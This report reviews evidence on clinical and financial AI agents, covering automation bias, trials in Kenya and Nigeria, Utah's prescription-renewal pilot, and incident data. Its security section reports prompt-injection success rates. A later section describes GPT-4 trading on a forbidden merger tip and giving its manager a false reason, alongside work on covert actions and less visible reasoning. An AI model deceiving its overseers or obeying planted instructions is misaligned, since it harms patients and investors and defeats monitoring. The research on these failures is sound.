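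People can also rely too little on AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that real doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model on average and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' and the AI's, so doctors and models do make different mistakes.

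*AI Consilium* cites two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though the size of the effect varied and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. All the language-model trials described above used written cases, but clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria have since used advice from language models while seeing patients.

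### Experience and the loss of skill

Experience offers some protection. When the AI's advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were roughly twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, found that the odds of automation bias among residents with more training were about a tenth of those among residents with less, but the sample was small.

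Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar result in pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse, which is a concern for hospitals that plan to speed up review.

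These findings make the possible loss of skill more worrying. The experienced readers learned by reading images without help, and a trainee who always sees the AI's answer may never develop the same resistance to its errors. Most experiments take each doctor only about an hour, which is too short to test this. Researchers would have to test doctors without AI, let them use it for months, and test them without it again, alongside similar doctors who had never used it. A hospital could run a rough version of this test by turning the AI off on randomly chosen days, which would also give its doctors practice.

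### Analysts and portfolio managers

All of these experiments involved clinicians, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review financial agents. But researchers first described automation bias in aviation and have since found it in many kinds of work, so financial analysts are probably susceptible too.

Analysts can often check a figure against a filing in a few minutes, which gives them an advantage over doctors. They are at a disadvantage with judgements, such as how to treat a restructuring charge, because they may never find out whether they were wrong.

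An investment firm could test its analysts directly by giving them a set of draft reports, some sound and some with a planted error such as the overlooked warehouse sale, and recording which trades they would release. The set must include sound drafts because a reviewer who rejected every draft would also catch every error.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The CORA results give the best reason to have reviewers commit to an answer first, since only doctors who already had the right answer caught the errors. But all of CORA's doctors committed first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. The final-diagnosis scores in Everett's trial also favour showing the AI's answer first. Telling people to guard against bias may do little. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found cognitive forcing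 strategies, which prompt a doctor to stop and consider alternatives, ineffective at reducing diagnostic bias.

Deciding first also uses up most of the time the agent was meant to save, so it makes the most sense for decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse.

### Showing evidence and uncertainty

Explanations seem to persuade people more than they help them check the AI's output. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors.

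Chanda and colleagues suggest more specific signals: the software could warn the doctor when its search found little, or distinguish a passage that proves the answer from one that only covers the same subject. They did not test these ideas, and a warning depends on the model's ability to recognise a weak answer, which Wu and colleagues consider unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading a model's visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker check.

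### Planting known errors in live work

A hospital could use the method of these experiments by occasionally adding a faulty draft to a doctor's queue. If the doctor signs it, the software would block it and tell her. The hospital could then measure how often its own staff catch errors, on its own system and at its normal pace of work. None of the trials above tested whether this would also keep doctors alert.

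The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. A hospital that planted only wrong doses and invented symptoms would learn little about whether its doctors notice a missing test. But omissions are hard to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove single facts completely from clinical notes, and 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

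### A second model as checker

A second model can check every draft without fatigue. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on AI-written consultation notes. They made pairs of notes identical except for one error, then had a checker score both against the transcript. Eight checker designs gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%.

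This is probably because "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the sound ones. Fox works for Composo, which runs automated checks of this kind, so the company had little to gain from a modest result.

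People are not obviously better than checkers at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as for other errors. But people and checkers may miss different omissions. *CARE* (2026) reports a small study in which three clinicians had independently marked only 52.2% of the omissions that a checker flagged. Some of the remaining flags were probably false alarms, but others would have been useful.

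Several different checkers together find more errors than one does alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. The worst caught 30, the best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could easily overwhelm a reviewer who reads every system's output. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models from different companies checked one another better than models from a single company did, and that a second model helped only if the model making the final decision was strong.

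A checker that reads the same record as the agent can't detect information that is missing from it. In the case of the woman with abdominal pain, nobody had written down that she had stopped taking her blood thinner, so any number of models could compare the agent's summary with her notes and find that they matched. Catching that error requires new information, for example from asking the patient or calling her pharmacy.

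## Trials in working clinics

Clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria have used language models for advice while seeing real patients. The models could not order tests or prescribe drugs, so these studies cover only the lowest of the four autonomy levels and are only indirect evidence about agents that treat people. Doctors who read the notes afterwards usually preferred those written with AI advice, but it is much less clear that the patients did better.

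### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult checks the officer's work. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the history or the prescription, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a comment. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can open, and red brings up a message the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

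Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool read notes from 5,666 of them. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

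These are large improvements, but the doctors could judge only what the notes contained. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Ratings by GPT-4.1 instead of doctors showed even larger reductions, of 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, which is a reason not to leave such ratings to a language model alone.

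Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients responded.

The software generated alerts for the group without AI Consult but kept them hidden, so Penda could compare how often each group left a serious problem uncorrected. Clinicians did not adopt the tool automatically. In the first month, those who saw the red alerts did only slightly better than those who didn't. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against one another, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The share of visits that set off a red alert in the first place also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool.

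### The randomised trial

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patient outcomes its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

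The panel also read 2,000 sets of notes and again rated those from the AI group higher. With the tool, the odds that the panel agreed with the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that it agreed with the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group, so patients did slightly worse with the tool. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

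The reversal probably arose because the two groups' patients came from different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of the failures in each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool than without it, because most of the patients it was used for attended the clinic where failures are common.

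Penda's clinics were also unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The adjusted estimate largely compares clinicians in the same clinic, so it is the better guide to the tool's effect. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of the 16, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker support than it appears.

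The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have cut the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. In a separate calculation, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a reduction of a quarter remains quite possible and would be good value at the model's average cost of four cents a patient. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

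The clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it before the trial. Penda's staff had used a previous version in nearly half of their consultations in the summer of 2024, and the randomised trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Any good habits they kept would have made the two groups more alike. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might achieve more in clinics that start from a lower standard.

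The trial gave some reassurance about safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the other group, and independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

### How clinicians responded to the advice

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued a red alert. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified.

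Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses they had ignored it or followed only part of it. Their main problem with red alerts was therefore relying on the AI too little. However, the panel worked from the records and may not have known, for example, that a patient could not afford a test.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review of Penda's records. Physicians examined 1,469 consultations from mid-2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of the 115, that advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes.

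The clinicians therefore kept harmful advice out of their notes 42% of the time, somewhat better than the catch rate of about a third in the experiments on reviewers. But they made no changes after 62% of the consultations, so in some cases they probably avoided the harmful advice by ignoring the tool. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

### Examining the same patients twice in Nigeria

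Both Penda studies found better notes but no clear evidence of better outcomes. A study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025 helps explain how that can happen. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine the same patients as the health workers who received the AI's advice.

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
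2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it as it was.
3. A physician examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The AI's advice played no part in this, so the study could not measure its effect on recovery.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms made these conditions plausible.
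5. The physician read the test results and then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was the revised one.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, and reported that the AI helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often, but included more tests that the physicians thought were useless.

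Academic physicians who had never met the patients saw a larger benefit from the AI's advice. They reviewed the plans for 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the first physician saw a high risk of harm or a large difference between the two plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced this by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients saw a reduction of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

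Much of this disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often led health workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave them more credit for this than the physicians on site did. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the physicians may have known that blood pressure was not why the patient had come, or doubted that she would keep taking the tablets. A hospital that judges an AI tool only by reading notes will miss the on-site physicians' view.

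The laboratory results also gave little support to the AI's advice. The advice led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. About 11% of the patients screened had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The advice did eliminate 30 unnecessary malaria tests, but one health worker misunderstood it and removed a malaria test that would have been positive. The advice was to confirm that the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

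The health workers were only slightly better than chance at telling useful advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians also make mistakes, but these results still give little support for relying on the person who receives the advice to filter it.

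### AMIE's first real patients

AMIE did more of the work itself than the tools in Kenya and Nigeria. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE questioned 100 adults by text chat before their urgent appointments at a Boston primary care practice. It chose its own questions, revised its list of possible diagnoses as the patient answered, and then presented them for the patient to discuss with a doctor. The doctor received the transcript and made all care decisions.

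A second physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but no chat had to be stopped. Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisor spoke to the patient on three occasions, once because AMIE had stated that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version later published in *The Lancet*, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where a conversational mistake might be more dangerous.

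Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see their doctor. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of these cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Three physicians determined the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later. In just over half of the cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a doctor who might have already read AMIE's list. This could have made AMIE look somewhat more accurate than it was.

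Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and could also read the transcript. Specialists had clearly preferred AMIE's plans in the simulated consultations, but evaluators did not prefer them in this clinic.

Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, according to Live Well News. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chats saved time or improved care. It gives good reason for a larger trial but provides very little evidence about what AMIE would do without a physician watching.

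### Whether newer models would do better

AI companies have released several generations of models since these studies, so the results don't establish a limit on what current models can do. Penda used GPT-4o, which got 49% of the journal cases right in the first MAI-DxO study, and the best systems now get more than 80%. AMIE used Gemini 2.5. But a better model would solve only some of the problems these studies found.

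In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues tested how much of the problem came from missing information. They gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's and generated the advice again. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made about 1.25 recommendations per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, compared with 1.32 before. The health workers' poor notes therefore explain only a small part of the problem. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too, but much of the remaining problem probably came from the model, and a newer one should do better. When nobody has recorded a fact, an agent that questions the patient, as AMIE does, might help more than a better model.

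At Penda, the larger problem was getting clinicians to act on advice that was already mostly sound. A better model might earn more trust over time, but coaching made a difference with the same model. Korom and colleagues also found that when advice arrived late, clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient and were reluctant to change course. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models partly for this reason. A more accurate model could therefore do less good if it took a minute to answer.

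Researchers could test part of this without a new trial. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised records from their trial, along with the advice GPT-4o gave. Running a current model on the same records would show whether its advice is better. Only a new trial would show whether clinicians follow that advice and whether patients benefit.

### Larger trials and other kinds of AI

Breast screening shows that much larger trials of medical AI are possible. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. They raised no more false alarms than the pairs did.

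Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women are better off, because some tumours would never have caused trouble. Cancers found between screenings are a better measure of benefit, since they include those that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the trial was eleven times the size of Penda's.

The software in the Swedish trial also did a much narrower job than a language model in primary care. It analysed one kind of image for one disease, so the researchers could compare every result with a later diagnosis. Penda's patients had coughs, rashes, injuries and infections, and most would have recovered whatever the clinician did. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that the outcomes that matter most, such as death, have many causes besides the AI, while those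 easiest to attribute to it matter less.

*Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of ten studies of AI decision support in routine outpatient care. Some of the tools helped to detect disease, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit. In a trial on muscle and joint problems, patients given usual care ended up with better physical function than those in the AI group.

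The best result for an AI working with little human help comes from diabetes prevention. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which adults at risk of diabetes got either a coaching app or a programme run by people. About 32% of each group reached the target, a combination of weight loss, exercise and blood sugar control, according to the Timmerman Report. Fewer people assigned to human coaches started their programme, so the app's advantage may partly be that it is easier to start. The app learned which messages, sent at what times, kept each person engaged. It did not use a language model or make diagnoses.

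No published trial appears to have measured how patients fare when an LLM agent diagnoses or treats them without a clinician approving each step. A trial under way at China Medical University comes somewhat closer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LLM-CoManage* describes it as comparing conventional care with care in which a language model helps clinicians and patients manage high blood pressure together with diabetes or abnormal blood fats. The trial began in June 2026 and aims to enrol 6,800 people, according to Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials.

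The blood pressure trial is more likely to give a clear result than Penda's was, even with fewer patients. Only about 2% of Penda's patients had a treatment failure, so the tool had few to prevent. Poorly controlled blood pressure is common among people with hypertension, and a clinic can measure it in a minute. A hospital planning its own trial of an agent could start with a long-term condition for the same reasons.

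## Accidents and systems already in use

Trials follow enrolled patients for a few weeks, so they can miss failures that appear only in ordinary use, when a system is also used with unusual patients, by hurried staff and by people who try to misuse it. There is still little public evidence about LLM agents in use. Utah has published results for an agent that renews prescriptions, but most of the well-documented accidents involve older kinds of software.

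### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah let an agent from the company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions, after waiving the rules that would have prevented it, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks a prescription-data network for anything more recent. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. Finally, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

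The service covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start patients on a drug, change a treatment plan or renew prescriptions for controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list also leaves out injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a plan to loosen human review in three phases. At first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, a doctor reviews renewals soon after they go out. In the final phase, doctors check only a random sample.

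Published accounts differ on when the first phase ends. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems put it at 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review puts it at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. With 20 classes, the per-class rule would require 5,000 reviews, and good results with blood pressure tablets would not allow the agent to renew antidepressants unsupervised. For the second phase, Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases.

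Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Up to that point, the agent had been drafting renewals for a doctor to approve, though some news reports describe it as autonomous.

Utah published five months of results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the agent recommended renewing about 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other six. They thought 19 of the 28 referrals were right and nine were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's AI office welcomed the overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

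The 66 agreements out of 72 amount to 91%, but Fierce Healthcare also reports 97%, which includes renewals that only a second doctor accepted. That doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had held back, and sided with the agent in about two-thirds of them. This second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, so 91% is the fairer figure.

Even that number only loosely indicates how often the agent was right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they could not account for facts it had failed to collect. If they resembled the doctors in the experiments on automation bias, they also missed some errors they could have caught from that information. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that the state has since started an independent evaluation and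 removed one drug from the list.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its agent and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

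The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The board objected that a renewal calls for a fresh look at the patient. The American College of Physicians likewise argues that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness, and opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

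This is a fair objection to the third phase, but the agent's renewals should be compared with the way doctors renew prescriptions now. Doctronic points out that doctors often renew them without any contact with the patient. An agent that asks a patient about dizziness may get more information than a busy doctor who approves the renewal without asking, though the doctor may have the patient's full record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to that record, and the slides for the board list better record access among the changes to the pilot.

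Utah is expanding the programme before these questions have answers. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that such programmes invite "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did.

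### Reports of harm from clinical software

ECRI put the misuse of consumer chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, but people mostly use those products without a clinician. Reports about the tools that hospitals buy are harder to interpret.

The best-documented failure is a sepsis alarm sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

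No accident report had revealed this. A doctor whose patient develops sepsis without an alert has little reason to blame the software, because it showed no visible fault. The researchers found the problem by checking every hospital stay, including those without an alert.

The FDA collects accident reports for medical devices. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

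Reuters described a disputed example in February 2026. The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions in a navigation system for sinus surgery before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards, some involving injured patients. The company said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused the injuries. The increase is worth investigating, but the reports were unconfirmed, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the number of operations.

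### Losses and penalties in finance

Xia and colleagues list "hallucination cascades", in which one invented fact can corrupt the steps that follow, among the open problems of trading agents. No firm appears to have published an account of such a cascade costing it money. The clearest public losses come from Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money in late 2025 to trade cryptocurrency futures. After just over two weeks, two had made money and four had lost between roughly 30% and 63%. The market was very volatile and the models traded with borrowed money, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform trading ordinary shares under sensible limits.

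The best-known example of faulty AI-written research is a consulting report by Deloitte Australia. In October 2025, the firm agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for the report, which reviewed the country's welfare system, after an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte's own checks had missed this, though wrong citations are among the easiest errors to detect.

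The best-known penalties concern what firms said about their models or how they controlled them. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the hedge fund firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in a case about conventional trading models. Staff had known since 2019 that employees could change the models without approval, and one employee made such changes. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds that were harmed.

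### Knight Capital

Faulty automation can lose money much faster than any of these cases suggest. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router lost Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The router was ordinary software with no AI in it. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains what happened.

| What happened | The safeguard that was missing |
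|---|---|
| A technician installed new code on seven of eight servers | A second person to check the installation |
| On the eighth server, the new orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 | Removal of unused code |
| The old function kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled | A test of the function after engineers changed related code in 2005 |
| Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error | An alarm that someone had to answer |
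| Unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | Software that enforced the limit |
| Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which spread the fault to them | A rehearsed way to shut the system down |

The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and merged with a rival the following year.

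Several people were watching the system that morning, and they made the fault worse because they did not understand it. A portfolio manager who supervises an LLM agent could be in the same position, since the agent may take different steps each day. If she needs five minutes to work out what is wrong, a fault on Knight's scale would cost $50 million before she acts. Only a software-enforced limit works quickly enough, and US law already requires brokers to have such limits.

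### Security tests

Knight's loss was an accident, but some people also want agents to fail. An agent reads referral letters, web pages and company announcements by outsiders, and some of that text may be intended to change what the agent does.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., 2025), planted instructions altered the models' medical advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations. The main test used small models, so the rate may be lower for the best models. In *FinVault* (2026), a set of security tests for agents that handle financial tasks, attacks succeeded at average rates of up to 50% against the weaker models and 6.7% against the most resistant.

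A rate of 6.7% is still too high for an agent that can move money. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Outside reviewers also found weaknesses in Doctronic's system when they tried to misuse it. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that fixed blocks prevent the agent from supplying controlled drugs without authorisation.

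Those blocks are a better defence than teaching a model to recognise bad instructions. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's risk depends on its capability, its access and the controls around it. An agent that reads documents from strangers should not be able to send an order or a prescription unless a separate check can stop it.

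### A trading agent that hid its reasons

An agent can also break a rule without being attacked. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm. A simulated colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that trading on such information was forbidden, but it made the trade in roughly three-quarters of runs. In about 90% of those, it gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

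The researchers had designed the situation to be tempting, and the model traded less often when they reduced the pressure. The experiment therefore shows that a model can behave this way without being told to deceive, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real firm.

Later models can do much better on broadly similar tests. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert, forbidden actions from 13% to 0.4%. But few of those tests resembled trading. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

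Scheurer and colleagues could tell that GPT-4 was hiding its reasons because they could read its private written reasoning. This method is becoming less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A firm can still record everything an agent reads before each trade and compare that record with the reason the agent gives. If the manager in the experiment had seen the tip in such a record, the false explanation would have been obvious.

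### Why few reports do not mean few errors

Suppose a hospital uses an agent for 50,000 patients a year and it seriously harms one in 1,000, or 50 people. Staff recognise the software's part in ten of those cases and report two. A second hospital uses a safer agent that harms only ten patients, but its staff report five of those cases. Anyone who compared only the number of reports would choose the first agent, which harmed five times as many patients.

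In real data, the number of patients is usually also unknown. A wrong diagnosis is hard to trace to software because the disease may have been difficult to recognise and a doctor signed the decision. In finance, a firm can blame a loss on the market and has little reason to publish the details.

A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, including in Utah. Doctronic must report harms "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who faints after renewing the wrong blood pressure tablet may go to an emergency department that has never heard of the company, and neither Doctronic nor the state would learn of the harm.

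Incident reports are much better for learning how a system can fail than how often it does. A thorough investigation of a single case, such as Knight's, can identify half a dozen missing safeguards. Measuring how often an agent fails requires looking for harm in patients who have not complained. Penda's researchers did this by phoning patients after their visits. Utah could do it by comparing hospital admissions among people who renew prescriptions through the agent with admissions among similar people who renew the same drugs through a clinic.

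## What errors cost and how much testing would bound them

Before counting an agent's failures, a hospital or fund has to decide how many it can accept and how many cases it must test to show that the agent meets that standard. Both calculations are fairly simple, but most of the inputs below are invented round numbers or rates from small studies, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

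### What gets past the reviewer

When a doctor reviews an agent's drafts, a serious error can reach the patient in two ways. The agent makes an error that the doctor misses, or the agent's draft is sound and the doctor makes a new error in responding to it. The Nigerian health worker who deleted a needed malaria test did the second. The expected harm is:

harm = cases × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × i] × s

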